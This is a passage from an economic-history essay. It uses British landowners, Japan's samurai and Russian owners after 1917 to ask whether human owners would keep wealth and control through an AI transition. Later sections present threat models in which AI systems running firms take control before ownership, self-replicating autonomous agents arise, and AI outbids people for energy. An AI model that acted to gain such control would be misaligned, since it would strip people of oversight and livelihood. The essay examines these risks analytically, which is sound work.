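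The veto mattered to landowners because of the tax on inheritance. Parliament introduced estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 percent. It doubled the top rate from 20 to 40 percent in 1919 and had raised it to 65 percent by 1941. If an estate paid 8 percent each time an owner died, and the heirs added no savings and avoided no tax, 78 percent of it would remain after three deaths. At 40 percent, only 22 percent would remain. Parliament's control of public money reassured the wealthy in 1689 because its members were wealthy too. Parliament and its power to tax survived, but by 1919 most of the voters it answered to owned no land.

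Large landowners sold a lot of land after the First World War, often to the tenants who farmed it. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, quote an estimate that a quarter of England changed hands between 1917 and 1921. Taxes and debts forced some of these sales, but selling could also be profitable. By the 1920s land yielded about 3 percent a year and securities 7 to 8 percent, so a family that sold a £100,000 estate and bought securities could raise its annual income from £3,000 to more than £7,000.

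The sales also reduced much of the political anger over land. Just before the war, the Liberal politician David Lloyd George was preparing a national campaign against the landlords, with a new Ministry of Land. By 1950 the land question had disappeared, partly because reformers had got some of what they wanted, according to an essay in Reviews in History.

### What the families kept

In 1919 the 9th Duke of Marlborough wrote to *The Times*, under the heading "Old Order Doomed", that new death duties would make it impossible for heirs like his to carry on. The historian F. M. L. Thompson reported in his *Presidential Address* (1990) to the Royal Historical Society that seventy years later the duke's grandson still lived in Blenheim Palace, with 11,500 acres around it, and ranked among the 200 richest people in Britain, although the estate had perhaps half the acreage of the 1880s.

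Thompson also gives an example of why owners' own complaints are poor evidence. In 1910 the politician Walter Long said that landowners like himself, with no other income, were having to sell, but he was a director of the Great Western Railway, chaired a brewery and owned property in Canada.

To measure how peers' wealth changed, Bond and Morton searched for the probate grants, which record what people leave at death, of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. They found grants for about three-quarters of them. *The British aristocracy*, their summary in The Conversation, reports that the average peer left more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. On average, peers stayed among the richest 1 percent throughout.

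British peers' fortunes held up until after the First World War, even though farmland lost almost two-thirds of its price between the 1870s and the early twentieth century. This timing doesn't fit the usual account, in which cheap American grain ruined the aristocracy from the 1870s. When peers' fortunes did fall, they fell together with those of other rich people. The richest 1 percent owned about 70 percent of Britain's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton conclude that the peers lost wealth because they were rich, and that owning land had little to do with it.

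That conclusion is probably too strong. Their figures leave out property tied up in family settlements, which covered most of the great estates, so a fall in the value of the land would hardly show except through the income it paid. The membership of the peerage also changed. An earlier article, Bond and Morton's *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), found that businessmen who received new titles were much richer than the old landed peers, and that their fortunes hid a decline among the old families between the wars. One of the new peers, Baron Winterstoke, came from the Wills tobacco family. Newcomers had overtaken many of the old landowners, and because some of these newcomers then became lords, the peerage looked more durable than the old families were.

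The families that did best often owned land under a growing city. The Dukes of Westminster leased plots in London's West End to builders and collected ground rent, and when a long lease ended, the family got the building as well. Reformers' campaign to let leaseholders buy the ground under their homes failed, and Parliament gave some leaseholders that right only in 1967. The family had not foreseen this when the land was pasture, but happened to own the kind of land that industrial growth made scarcer.

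For ordinary rich families, inherited advantage fades slowly. Economists who followed people with rare surnames through probate records from 1858 to 2012 found that each generation kept about 70 to 75 percent of its parents' advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a family with 100 times the average wealth would have 25 to 32 times the average in the next generation and two to three times after five generations, or about 150 years. Industrial growth, two world wars and the welfare state did little to change the rate. A fortune can therefore protect great-grandchildren through major upheaval, but it seldom keeps a family among the very richest.

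### Why Millidge expects the same for people

In 1780 Britain's landowners had most of the country's capital and controlled its government, and canals, railways and factories would soon need a great deal of that capital. Millidge argues that the landowners should have stayed on top if owning capital were enough. He imagines an AI economy in which people own everything at the start, growth is peaceful and nobody breaks the law, and gives five reasons why people would still lose their lead.

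A new economy runs on new kinds of capital. Nobody could double a field's harvest every few years, but a profitable mill could pay for a second and a third. Allen's figures support Millidge on this point, since the average return on capital rose from about 9 percent in 1759 to 20 percent in 1867. British law made it harder for landowners to move their money out of land. Family settlements, like entails, were meant to protect a family's title to its estate, so they kept heirs from freely selling it, and Parliament loosened these rules only from 1882. In an AI economy, the best returns might come from computing power, AI systems, or assets nobody has thought of yet.

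Millidge thinks the obvious remedy, owning a small part of everything, is harder than it sounds. Growth in an industrial revolution is concentrated in a few sectors, and much of it happens in firms that outsiders cannot buy into. Many manufacturers began with a small loan and one workshop and grew by reinvesting their profits, so they never needed landowners' money.

This reason looks weaker today. Someone with £100 can buy an index fund and own a slice of most large listed firms, while no landowner in 1800 could buy anything like it. AI firms also need data centres that cost billions, so their founders have to sell large stakes to outside investors, whereas a mill owner could manage with a small loan. But index funds hold few of the fast-growing private firms that Trammell and Patel describe, so an index investor would keep up with listed firms but fall behind the economy as a whole to the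 extent that private firms grew faster.

Millidge's third reason is that owners cannot capture all the value that others create with their property. A landlord who let a field to a farmer knew roughly what it would yield, so he could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. Suppose a manufacturer then wants the same field because it lies beside a fast stream. It is worth £500 a year to him as a mill site, but the landlord knows only that it has always earned £50 as pasture, so he accepts £80. The manufacturer keeps the other £420 and can invest it. To prevent this, the landlord would have to understand milling as well as the manufacturer does, and competing landlords would have to agree not to undercut him. Human investors might understand an AI system's plans even less well than landlords understood milling, and they would miss some of the gain wherever they underestimated what the system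 could earn with their capital.

A further reason is that shareholders are scattered and busy, while managers know the company in detail and think about little else. Owners can usually prevent the worst abuses but cannot direct the business. If AI systems ran companies faster than people could follow, owners would have even less say, and Millidge suspects that control would pass to the systems well before ownership did.

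AI that was aligned with its owners' wishes would largely remove both of these problems. The investor's own systems would value a site accurately, and the company's systems would run it for her benefit. To be in the same position, a landowner in 1800 would have needed surveyors and mill managers who cared only about making him richer. Human agents are rarely so devoted, so the British experience cannot show how owners would fare with fully aligned AI, but it does suggest what to expect if alignment is only partial.

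### The arithmetic of leakage

The remaining reason is mathematical. Suppose that in each round of growth all capital is reinvested, and 1 percent of what the existing owners would have received goes to newcomers. The owners keep 99 percent of their share each time, so after n rounds they hold

$$s_n = (1-\lambda)^n$$

of the total, where λ is the part that leaks. At 1 percent, their share halves in about 69 rounds. At 10 percent it takes about seven. Millidge concludes that owners can keep their position in a growing economy only if they capture essentially everything. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter and the loss quicker.

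The result depends on whether newcomers take part of all wealth in each round, as the formula assumes, or part of only the new wealth. In the second case, old owners keep what they had, and their share falls more slowly. If the economy doubles and an owner loses 1 percent of his part of the new wealth to newcomers, he ends with 1.99 times his old wealth while total wealth has grown to 2 times its old level, so his share falls by half a percent.

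| Leak to newcomers | Rounds until owners' share halves, if the leak applies to all wealth | Doublings of the economy until it halves, if the leak applies only to new wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 138 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.4 |

An economy that doubled 138 times would be more than 10^41 times its original size, which is physically impossible. On this second reading, a 1 percent leak is harmless, and Millidge is wrong that anything short of complete capture is fatal. His argument then depends on the leak being large. He thinks it is, and guesses that existing owners have kept less than half of the value in past periods of growth. With a 50 percent leak, their share would halve after 2.4 doublings, which would take about 84 years at 2 percent annual growth and less than two and a half years if the economy doubled every year.

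By then the economy would be about 5.3 times as large, and the old owners would be about 2.7 times as rich as before.

### Who the newcomers would be

In Britain the newcomers were people, so a tobacco merchant could own his warehouse, leave it to his children and sue anyone who took it. If the law does not let AI systems own anything, the £420 from the mill site must go to a person, company or government. Humans would then still hold 100 percent of wealth, however much the existing owners lost, and the dispute would be over who gained. The gains might go to founders, executives or states, or to the patient, rich investors whom Trammell and Patel expect to win.

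A rule against AI ownership protects people's legal title more than their control. An AI system that managed a company could choose its own suppliers and reinvest all the profits every year, paying no dividend, while the register still listed human shareholders. Those shareholders would have no more control than the family in the first section whose flats a ministry ran, and unlike the family, they might receive no income. Millidge therefore wants to stop people from creating populations of AI agents that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He sees little commercial reason to build such agents, since obedient ones would be more useful to their owners. But he worries that they could come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies that gradually give their systems more independence.

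Even if people lost their lead, Millidge thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance while the human share of the economy shrank towards zero. He expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power. Something similar happened to British landowners, whose rents had fallen to a twentieth of national income by 1867 but who kept a veto in the Lords until 1911. Heavy death duties came only after that. During those decades, landowners could still use the law to protect themselves while they moved their money into other assets. If AI made the economy grow much faster, people might have only a few years to do the same.

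The landowners also lost power to people who had reasons to leave them comfortable. Manufacturers relied on the same courts to protect their own property, and many wanted titles and country houses. Some of the new rich married into the old families. For example, the 9th Duke of Marlborough avoided financial disaster by marrying Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress. AI systems might not need human courts, and they would have no use for titles or country houses.

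People with a shrinking share of a growing economy can still become better off, but only in things the economy can produce more of. The landowners could afford more of nearly everything in 1867 than in 1688 because Britain made or imported far more of it. The same may not be true of land and energy if their supply cannot keep up with demand. Suppose one person's wealth grows tenfold while the rest of the economy grows a thousandfold. If prices of manufactured goods stay the same, she can buy ten times as many of them. But her share of all wealth falls to about a hundredth of what it was, and so does the share she could buy at auction of a fixed supply of land. Millidge has a similar concern about people's long-term survival, because AI systems that needed the same energy might outbid them for it.

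## Japan's samurai after 1868

Japan's samurai lost their hereditary incomes within a decade, whereas Britain's landowners had more than a century to move their money into other assets. The government that ended the samurai's incomes was led by men from their own class. It had taken power in a coup, but it ended the incomes by decree, in stages and with some compensation.

The samurai were a hereditary warrior class of about 400,000 households, or 5 percent of the population. Until the sixteenth century many lived on their own land. Their lords, the daimyo, then moved them into towns, taxed the villages directly and paid each samurai a stipend, mostly in rice. The stipend depended on the family's rank and passed from father to son. It was measured in koku, a unit of about 180 litres, traditionally reckoned as a year's rice for one person. A stipend was therefore a claim on the lord's tax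 revenue, more like a state pension than a landed estate.

When the long civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, the samurai became officials but kept their military ranks. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, describes a public sector that was bloated from the start, because each domain had turned a whole army into a civil service. By the nineteenth century, samurai stipends accounted for more than half of a typical domain's spending. After the central government took over the stipends in 1871, they accounted for more than 30 percent of its spending.

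### Eight years of cuts

For more than two centuries, the heads of the Tokugawa family held the title of shogun and dominated 250 to 300 daimyo, lords who each governed a domain. The emperor had almost no power. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogun's government later signed treaties that exempted Westerners from Japanese law and stopped Japan from setting its own tariffs. Many samurai saw the treaties as surrender. In November 1867 the shogun handed his authority back to the emperor, hoping to remain the most influential lord at court. Activists from two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, staged a coup in January 1868 to shut him out, and their armies won the civil war that followed. Most of the activists were low-ranking samurai whom the old hierarchy had kept out of high office.

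The new government first cut the incomes of the defeated shogun's retainers. Nakamura estimates in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* that their stipends had fallen by 82 percent by January 1870. In 1869 the other daimyo formally returned their lands to the emperor but stayed on as governors. The government set each lord's personal income at a tenth of his domain's revenue and told him to reduce his retainers' stipends too. Many domains cut their senior samurai to a tenth of what they had received and spared the lowest ranks. By 1871 samurai stipends, excluding the lords' own incomes, had fallen by 44 percent.

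In August 1871 the government abolished the domains and replaced the daimyo with its own governors. It now had to pay every stipend in the country, but it could also cut them all at once. In January 1872 it let samurai without official posts take up farming or trade, and a year later it introduced conscription, which ended their monopoly on military service.

In December 1873 the government taxed samurai stipends at up to 35 percent, with the highest rates on the largest stipends, and planned to spend the money on the army that was replacing the samurai. It also offered to buy out stipends of less than 100 koku. A samurai who gave up a hereditary stipend got six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend(100Yen)*. The government extended the offer to larger stipends in 1874, and about 95,000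 people applied. Many soon spent the money on living costs and fell into poverty, so the government ended the scheme in July 1875.

In September 1875 the government began paying the remaining stipends in cash instead of rice. In March 1876 it banned samurai from wearing swords, and on 5 August it ordered that government bonds replace all remaining stipends, on terms that Nakamura describes.

| Yearly stipend | Recipients | Average bond | Interest rate | Interest as a share of old income, after tax |
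|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 60,527 yen | 5% | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 1,628 yen | 6% | 46–74% |
| 10 to 100 yen | 262,317 | 415 yen | 7% | 88–98% |

Another 35,304 people, whose domains had allowed them to buy and sell their stipends, received bonds paying 10 percent. Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond* reports that the compensation, including the earlier buy-outs, came to nearly half of Japan's national income in 1876. The government finished repaying the bonds in 1906, on schedule.

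Samurai lost much of their stipend income before the famous 1876 decree. Nakamura puts total stipends at 34.6 million yen a year before the cuts and 22.7 million in 1871. By 1879 the interest on the bonds, with an allowance for the buy-outs, was worth 14.5 million. On these rough figures, about three-fifths of the reduction came before the domains ended, while samurai still had a legal right to a stipend and only its size was changing.

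### One household's loss

The average bond in the largest group was 415 yen. If that equaled 13 years of a household's stipend, which was within the range for that group, the stipend had been about 32 yen a year. It might have been as much as 57 yen before the cuts that began in 1868, if the domain had reduced it by the average of 44 percent. At 7 percent interest, the bond paid 29 yen a year, so the conversion itself reduced the household's income by only about 9 percent.

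But 29 yen a year was only 8 sen a day, at 100 sen to the yen, when a construction labourer earned 24 sen. A poor family needed 100 to 120 yen a year, and Nakamura concludes that none of the low-ranking samurai, who made up 95 percent of those who received bonds, could live on the interest. They could not have lived on 32 yen either, so many of these households must already have had other earnings or been going into debt.

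The inflation that followed did more damage than the conversion. To pay for a war against samurai rebels in 1877, the government issued about 50 million yen in paper money that nobody could exchange for silver or gold. In *The Inflation in the Early Meiji Era*, Shindo (1954) attributes the price rises after 1877 mainly to this money. Rice rose from 5.16 yen a koku in 1877 to 10.47 yen in 1880, so the household's interest payment of 29 yen bought 2.8 koku instead of 5.6. Other prices rose less. Measured by an index of major commodities in Tokyo, the payment lost about 23 percent of its purchasing power over those three years.

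In 1875 the government switched samurai stipends from rice to cash, which moved the risk of inflation from the government to the samurai. The cash value of a rice stipend would have risen with the price of rice. Nakamura writes that the government made the switch partly to protect itself from rising rice prices.

By 1884 rice was back down to 5.37 yen a koku, so 29 yen would again have bought 5.4 koku. Most samurai no longer had their bonds by then. In the prefectures for which Nakamura has figures, which cover 31 percent of all the bonds, samurai still owned only 17.8 percent of the original amount in 1882–1883, and many of those bonds were mortgaged. Inflation had pushed down the price of the bonds just as their owners most needed money. The state kept its promise to pay and the titles remained valid, but a few years of low real income made most families sell.

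### Why most samurai did not fight

Four major revolts broke out within a year of the conversion. In the largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai followed Saigō Takamori, one of the leaders of the 1868 revolution. The government took eight months to defeat him. Yet as a minister in 1872, Saigō had enthusiastically backed a plan to cut samurai stipends by a third and exchange the rest for six years' income, which was far harsher for ordinary samurai than the terms of 1876. He left the government in 1873 after losing a dispute over whether to invade Korea.

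The great majority of samurai neither joined nor supported the revolts. Partial compensation probably helped keep them out. A samurai with a government bond could lose money if the government fell, whereas Russia's revolutionaries later took land and factories without paying the owners. The terms also divided the class, since the poorest kept nearly all of their current income and the richest lost more than half. In the same month as the conversion, the government let investors use the bonds as capital for new banks. Ōkuma Shigenobu, the finance minister, expected this to hold up the bonds' price and save samurai from distress.

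Satsuma fits this explanation poorly, because the biggest rebellion began there even though its samurai received some of the best terms. They held 92 percent of the tradable stipends, which the government exchanged for bonds worth ten years' income. The bonds paid 10 percent interest, so the annual interest equaled the old stipend.

Yamada puts more weight on leadership. In his account, the government tried to win over potential rebel leaders, such as daimyo, senior samurai and skilled administrators, with titles, offices or business opportunities. He calls this "elite redeployment". Those left out were poor and still divided by their old domains, so they struggled to act together. Saigō was a leader of national standing whom the government had failed to keep. The samurai revolts suggest that compensation can keep a scattered group quiet but may fail where people already have a leader and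 weapons.

### Soldiers the state could replace

Japan had been mostly at peace for more than two centuries before the government abolished stipends, so the samurai lost their military purpose long before they lost their income. Many daimyo could barely afford to pay them, but a lord who wanted to cut spending depended on them to run his domain and defend him. In Mito, a domain known for its early reforms, senior samurai who felt threatened forced their lord to abdicate.

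Conscription removed this protection. A farmer's son could learn to use a modern rifle in months and did not need a hereditary income. The government also made sure it had enough force before each big step. It brought troops from three domains under imperial command before it abolished the domains in 1871, and it had been conscripting commoners for more than three years when it ended the stipends. A privilege can evidently last for generations after its holders stop being useful, as long as the ruler has no other force to use against them.

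Japan's new leaders moved quickly largely because they feared the Western powers. They wanted a modern army and modern industry, but they distrusted foreign loans because they had seen debt lead to colonization elsewhere. The samurai's stipends were the obvious source of money. Yamada doubts that the foreign threat explains the reform, since other countries faced similar threats and failed to change. The threat gave Japan's leaders a motive, but they also needed the power to overrule the samurai, and few of them owed their position to the people who would lose most.

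Landowning farmers fared differently. The government began issuing them certificates of ownership in 1872, and in 1873 it set a land tax of 3 percent of each plot's value. Farmers rioted over how officials assessed their land, and after one wave of riots in December 1876 the authorities punished 57,000 people. But in 1877 the government cut the tax to 2.5 percent, partly to stop rural landlords from supporting the samurai rebels. It thus established property rights in land in the same years in which it abolished the samurai's right to stipends. This fits Rajan and Zingales's point about productive owners, since landowners paid most of the government's taxes and the samurai lived on them.

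The closest parallel to the samurai's stipends in an AI transition is income from the state, such as a pension or a future universal basic income. If AI systems replaced people as soldiers, workers and sources of tax, most people would be in roughly the position of the samurai in 1873, who were no longer needed for defence and lived on taxes that others paid. Shareholders would be less like the samurai as long as their companies paid the taxes.

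The samurai also show that a group may lose its income soon after it loses the power to resist. They kept their stipends through more than two hundred years of peace, then lost them less than four years after conscription began. An AI-run army could be ready sooner than a conscript army, and whoever commanded it would have less reason to offer compensation.

### Why the daimyo got more

The 519 people with the largest stipends, most of them former daimyo, made up 0.2 percent of bond recipients in 1876 and got 18 percent of the total value. Their average bond paid about 3,000 yen a year, roughly a hundred times what an ordinary samurai household received. They lost a larger share of their income in 1876 than poorer samurai did, but their 1869 settlement had been very favourable. The government had given each lord a tenth of his domain's revenue, which was often more than his household had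 been receiving.

The daimyo also escaped their domains' debts. Before 1871 more than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, which Yamada cites as one reason the daimyo gave up their domains so peacefully. The central government took over the debts it recognized, while samurai remained liable for their own.

The domains' creditors bore much of the cost. Nakamura calculates that the government in effect cancelled about 80 percent of what the domains had borrowed, by refusing some claims and paying others in bonds that soon traded far below their face value. Several big moneylenders in Osaka went bankrupt. But the government paid foreign lenders in cash, and it quietly let domains repay farmers who had paid taxes in advance, because those farmers might have rebelled. The legal strength of a claim seems to have mattered less than what the creditor could do if unpaid.

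The daimyo did well for a similar reason. They settled in 1869 and 1871, when the government was weak and expected some of them to resist. By 1876, when the government set the final terms for the samurai, it had a national army and tax system. The daimyo were also few enough to satisfy fairly cheaply, and they had influential friends. Kido Takayoshi, one of the government's leaders, objected to the harsher parts of the 1876 plan. The final version improved the terms for the very largest stipends and slightly worsened them for low-ranking samurai.

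The government also wanted the daimyo's capital. In 1877 they and other nobles pooled their bonds to found the Fifteenth National Bank, which lent the state 15 million yen for the war against Saigō. The loan helped to defeat samurai who were losing their incomes. The bank paid its shareholders dividends of 10 to 12 percent a year. The former lords had lost all control of their domains, but they kept an income.

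Few ordinary samurai became bankers. Basco and Tang cite figures in which samurai and nobles together supplied 76 percent of the capital of the new national banks in 1879, but this total mostly reflects the wealth of the former lords. Nakamura finds that the Fifteenth National Bank alone held more than 60 percent of the stipend bonds invested in these banks, and that samurai put only 12 percent of their own bonds into bank capital.

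### Offices and schools

Accounts of how the samurai fared afterwards differ. Yamada cites estimates that about 30 percent found work in the new state, initially holding nearly 80 percent of public jobs, and that more than half of samurai households eventually had income from the state or business. Nakamura writes that only a small part of the class found official posts and that most became drifters, wage earners or the urban poor. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Nakamura describes the first years after the conversion and counts wage work as a fall in status. In one survey of 342 samurai business projects that received government loans, 46 percent did well financially, 19 percent did badly and the rest fell in between.

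Samurai families were overrepresented in Japan's elite. Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues (2025), in *The Last or Lasting Samurai?*, searched directories of prominent people for men born between 1876 and 1878, just as the stipends ended. Samurai families were about 5 percent of the population but produced 32 percent of the leading public servants, 27 percent of the leading professionals, such as doctors and judges, and 12 percent of the leading business managers.

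Schooling is the most likely reason. Under the old order, few people other than samurai had studied beyond elementary level, and in the 1880s nearly half of all secondary pupils still came from samurai families. Their sons also had no family business to take over. When prefectures opened a second secondary school in the 1890s, the number of boys from samurai families who went on to become leading public servants rose by 79 percent among those young enough to attend. Most of the increase came from sons whose fathers had not been prominent, so inherited position cannot explain the increase.

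The old upper class recovered more slowly. *Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change* (2017), which covers 2,980 members of the government elite, found that few early leaders had fathers from the former elite. The share who did rose as the new regime stabilized, although the share with commoner fathers also kept growing.

These successes were not typical of samurai families. According to Ichimura and colleagues, only about 8 in every 1,000 boys from samurai families reached one of these leading positions, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 commoners.

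The samurai were nevertheless better off than people might be after full automation. They lost their stipends and their role as soldiers, but they could still work, and the new state needed people who could read, keep accounts and govern a district. Nobody could confiscate their education, and it became more valuable as the country modernized. AI that could do the work of officials, teachers and doctors would also take away the value of that education. People would then have to live on whatever compensation they had obtained, which most samurai could not have done.

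## Russia's owners after 1917

Russia's revolutionaries took estates, banks, big factories and savings within about eight months and paid the owners nothing, whereas Japan's government gave the samurai some compensation for the income it took from them. The old Russian state had already collapsed, along with the police, courts and army that had protected property.

### From the tsar's fall to the decrees

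By early 1917 Russia had been fighting Germany for two and a half years. Its economy had held up no worse than its neighbours'. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimate that Russian output in 1917 was 18 percent below its 1913 level, while the continental powers lost 23 percent on average. But peasants could find little to buy in wartime, so they sold less grain, and the cities ran short of bread. In March food protests filled the streets of Petrograd, the capital. The soldiers ordered to suppress them joined in, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated.

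A Provisional Government of liberals and moderate socialists took over. It left landlords with legal title to their land and postponed land reform until an elected assembly could decide it, but it had no force willing to defend the estates. Peasants began dividing them up during the summer, and many soldiers, who were mostly peasants, deserted to claim a share. In November the Bolsheviks, the communist party led by Vladimir Lenin, overthrew the government in a coup.

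The Second All-Russian Congress of Soviets issued its *Decree on the Land* (1917) on 8 November. It abolished landlords' ownership without compensation and gave local peasant bodies control of the estates, including their livestock, tools and buildings. In many districts this confirmed seizures that peasants had already made. A law of February 1918, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Socializing the Land* (1918), ended all property rights in land, water and forests and forbade anyone to sell, lease or inherit the right to use land.

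The government nationalized the banks on 27 December 1917, according to the list of decrees in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet History*. It soon stopped all interest and dividend payments, and in February it confiscated the private banks' share capital. On 3 February 1918 it cancelled the debts of all earlier Russian governments. The Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans of tsar's and Provisional* puts the total at 60 billion rubles, including 16 billion owed abroad. Poorer Russians could exchange up to 10,000 rubles of old bonds for a new loan, but the decree did not exempt foreigners. Russian creditors would have lost nearly everything even without the decree, because hyperinflation soon made the ruble almost worthless.

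Industry changed hands in a less orderly way. The Soviet official Miliutin (1918), in *Results of Nationalization of Industry*, counted 304 firms that central or local authorities had taken over by mid-May 1918. In June the government nationalized large-scale industry as a whole, and in November 1920 it extended the order to small firms. By then it hardly knew which firms it owned. The Central Executive Committee and Council of People's Commissars (1921) ruled in *Denationalization of Industry* that a firm covered by the 1920 order belonged to the state only if officials had actually taken it over, for example by appointing a manager.

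### What foreign creditors lost

By 1914 Russia was the world's largest net international debtor, according to Malik (2013) in *Bankers and Bolsheviks*, and France had lent it the most. The French government had helped sell Russian bonds to the public since the 1890s to strengthen its alliance with the tsar. Oosterlinck (2004) reports in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* that French investors had put 15 to 18 billion francs into Russian bonds and shares before the war. They held 40 to 45 percent of Russia's government debt, or at least four-fifths of the government debt held by foreigners.

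When the French government registered claims in 1919, 1.6 million people came forward. Russian securities made up about a third of the foreign securities in French hands but only about 4.5 percent of French private wealth. The loss could ruin a family that had put its savings into them, but the country as a whole could bear it.

What bondholders recovered depended on their nationality.

| Bondholders | What they received |
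|---|---|
| Japanese | Their own government bought the bonds at no loss to them |
| German | The Soviet government recognized their bonds and agreed to pay in gold |
| Italian | Italian state bonds worth about half the face value |
| French | The right to pay for part of a 1918 war loan with unpaid Russian coupons |

The Soviets accepted the German claims in the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in March 1918, after a German offensive met little resistance. As in Japan in the 1870s, creditors with a strong state behind them did better than others with equally valid contracts.

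French negotiators kept seeking compensation for years. In 1926 the Soviet Union offered to pay 60 million francs a year if France lent the same amount back for Soviet purchases, but the offer led to no agreement (Bonin, *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris*, 2018). In November 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million. France had claimed about $30 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts*, so the settlement covered a little over 1 percent. Split among the 400,000 remaining bondholders, it would have come to about $1,000 each, but they had to share it with others who had lost property in Russia. In its reply to Donnedieu de Vabres (*Question écrite n° 5390*), the French government called this the most France could have hoped for.

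### Two years of hope

On the day after the decree cancelling Russia's bonds appeared in print, a bond issued in 1906 still traded in Paris at 55 percent of its face value. Oosterlinck collected its price for every trading day of 1918 and 1919 and found that it never fell below 45 percent. On 21 October 1919, twenty months after the repudiation, it stood at 62.5 percent. If investors had expected either full repayment or nothing, and had ignored interest and risk, a price of 55 percent would have meant that they thought repayment slightly more likely than not.

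Bondholders thought several parties might pay them. The White armies, who were fighting the Bolsheviks in a civil war, promised to honour the tsar's debts. Countries that broke away from Russia, such as Poland, might take on a share, the French government might rescue its own citizens, or the Bolsheviks might change their minds. The American ambassador, Francis, reported in *The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State* that the Bolshevik decree cancelled foreign debts only "to the extent present government has power".

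The bond's price moved with news of the civil war. It rose 8.7 percent in a day on rumours of a counter-revolution in April 1918, and about 8 percent in three days when White troops reached Orel, on the way to Moscow, in October 1919. It fell about 6 percent that December when a revolt broke out against the White leader Alexander Kolchak. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane, 2006) separates movements specific to the Russian bond from those of the whole Paris market, and links the former to the civil war, talks with the Soviets and hopes of a bailout. It concludes that the price mostly reflected dramatic events that investors expected but that never happened. Economists call this a peso problem. A price can be reasonable at the time and still look foolish afterwards because the outcome investors were betting on did not happen.

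*Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun* (Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz, 2008) measures part of investors' hope of repayment by comparing the prices of a Russian bond that traded in both Paris and London. Wartime rules stopped investors from buying the bond in one city and selling it in the other, so the two prices could differ. They did not differ significantly before the repudiation, but afterwards the bond was worth about 6 percent more in Paris. French investors remembered that their government had repaid about half of what French investors lost when Mexico repudiated its debts in the 1860s, and British investors had no such precedent. The gap measures only the extra hope of a French rescue, so most of the price must have rested on other hopes, which British investors shared.

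Very few bonds traded for months at a time, so anyone selling a large holding might have got less than the quoted price. Even so, a small saver had almost two years to recover about half the face value. The repudiated bonds were still being traded in the 1990s, according to *Russian loans never die* (Toussaint, 2017). If markets behaved the same way during an AI transition, a high share price would be weak evidence that shareholders' claims were safe.

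### The collapse of output

Markevich and Harrison have pieced together what Russia produced in these years, within the Soviet Union's later borders.

| Year | National income (1913 = 100) | Large-scale industry | Farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 73 | 80 |
| 1918 | 50 | 31 | 61 |
| 1919 | 43 | 17 | 53 |
| 1921 | 38 | 16 | 45 |
| 1924–25 | 84 | 63 | 99 |
| 1927–28 | 110 | 118 | 111 |

Russia's output fell more deeply in the years after 1917 than in any other crisis of the twentieth century. Markevich and Harrison blame the Bolsheviks' confiscations more than the fighting, because output fell fastest before the civil war reached its height in 1919, and fell most in the industries that the state took over. By their figures, the output of large-scale industry fell by 57 percent between 1917 and 1918, while that of small-scale industry, which the state mostly left alone until 1920, fell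 by only 6 percent.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the seizures. Large factories had been making weapons, and peace with Germany ended those orders in March 1918. The factories also needed coal and metal from far away, and rail and river transport shrank by almost three-quarters that year. The records for 1918 are also the worst of the period. The general order to nationalize large industry came only in June, by which time much of the year's damage may already have been done.

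Armed brigades took whatever grain a peasant family had beyond its own needs, so the family had no reason to grow more than it could eat. Harvests shrank for three years running, though bad weather and the war also contributed. When the rains failed in 1921, the villages had no reserves, and a catastrophic famine followed.

In March 1921 Lenin's government retreated to a New Economic Policy, which replaced grain requisitioning with a fixed tax, let peasants sell the rest of their grain, and allowed private trade and small private firms. The government kept the banks, the large factories and foreign trade. Recovery began the next year, and national income had passed its 1913 level by 1926–27, but income per person did not do so until the 1930s. Landlords never got their estates back, and foreign creditors remained unpaid.

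### Does seizure destroy what it takes?

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, takes this collapse as proof that expropriation ruins those who carry it out. He uses it to argue for letting AI systems own property, but the reasoning applies to any powerful group. The other 49 American states could easily overpower Alaska and divide its wealth of about a trillion dollars. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder whether they were next. People would stop working and investing, and the states that took the wealth would find little to buy with it.

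Fernando Borretti answers arguments of this kind in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026). He writes that states that respect property have done better because people run the companies and do the work, and people work less if they expect to lose what they earn. He argues that an obedient AI would not react this way. A government could take a missile company from its shareholders and put generals and politicians on the board, and the AI that ran it would keep making missiles the next day.

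Borretti pictures the economy after full automation as a pyramid, with machines doing all the work at the bottom, the state holding the monopoly of force at the top, and a thin layer of people who own the machines in between. Aristocrats once supplied the army with officers and the government with administrators, but these owners would supply nothing. A state might leave them alone in peacetime, but in a war for survival it would want their factories. When the owners sued, the state would arrest them and take their assets. Borretti expects little resistance from everyone else, who would have lost their jobs and have little sympathy for billionaires.

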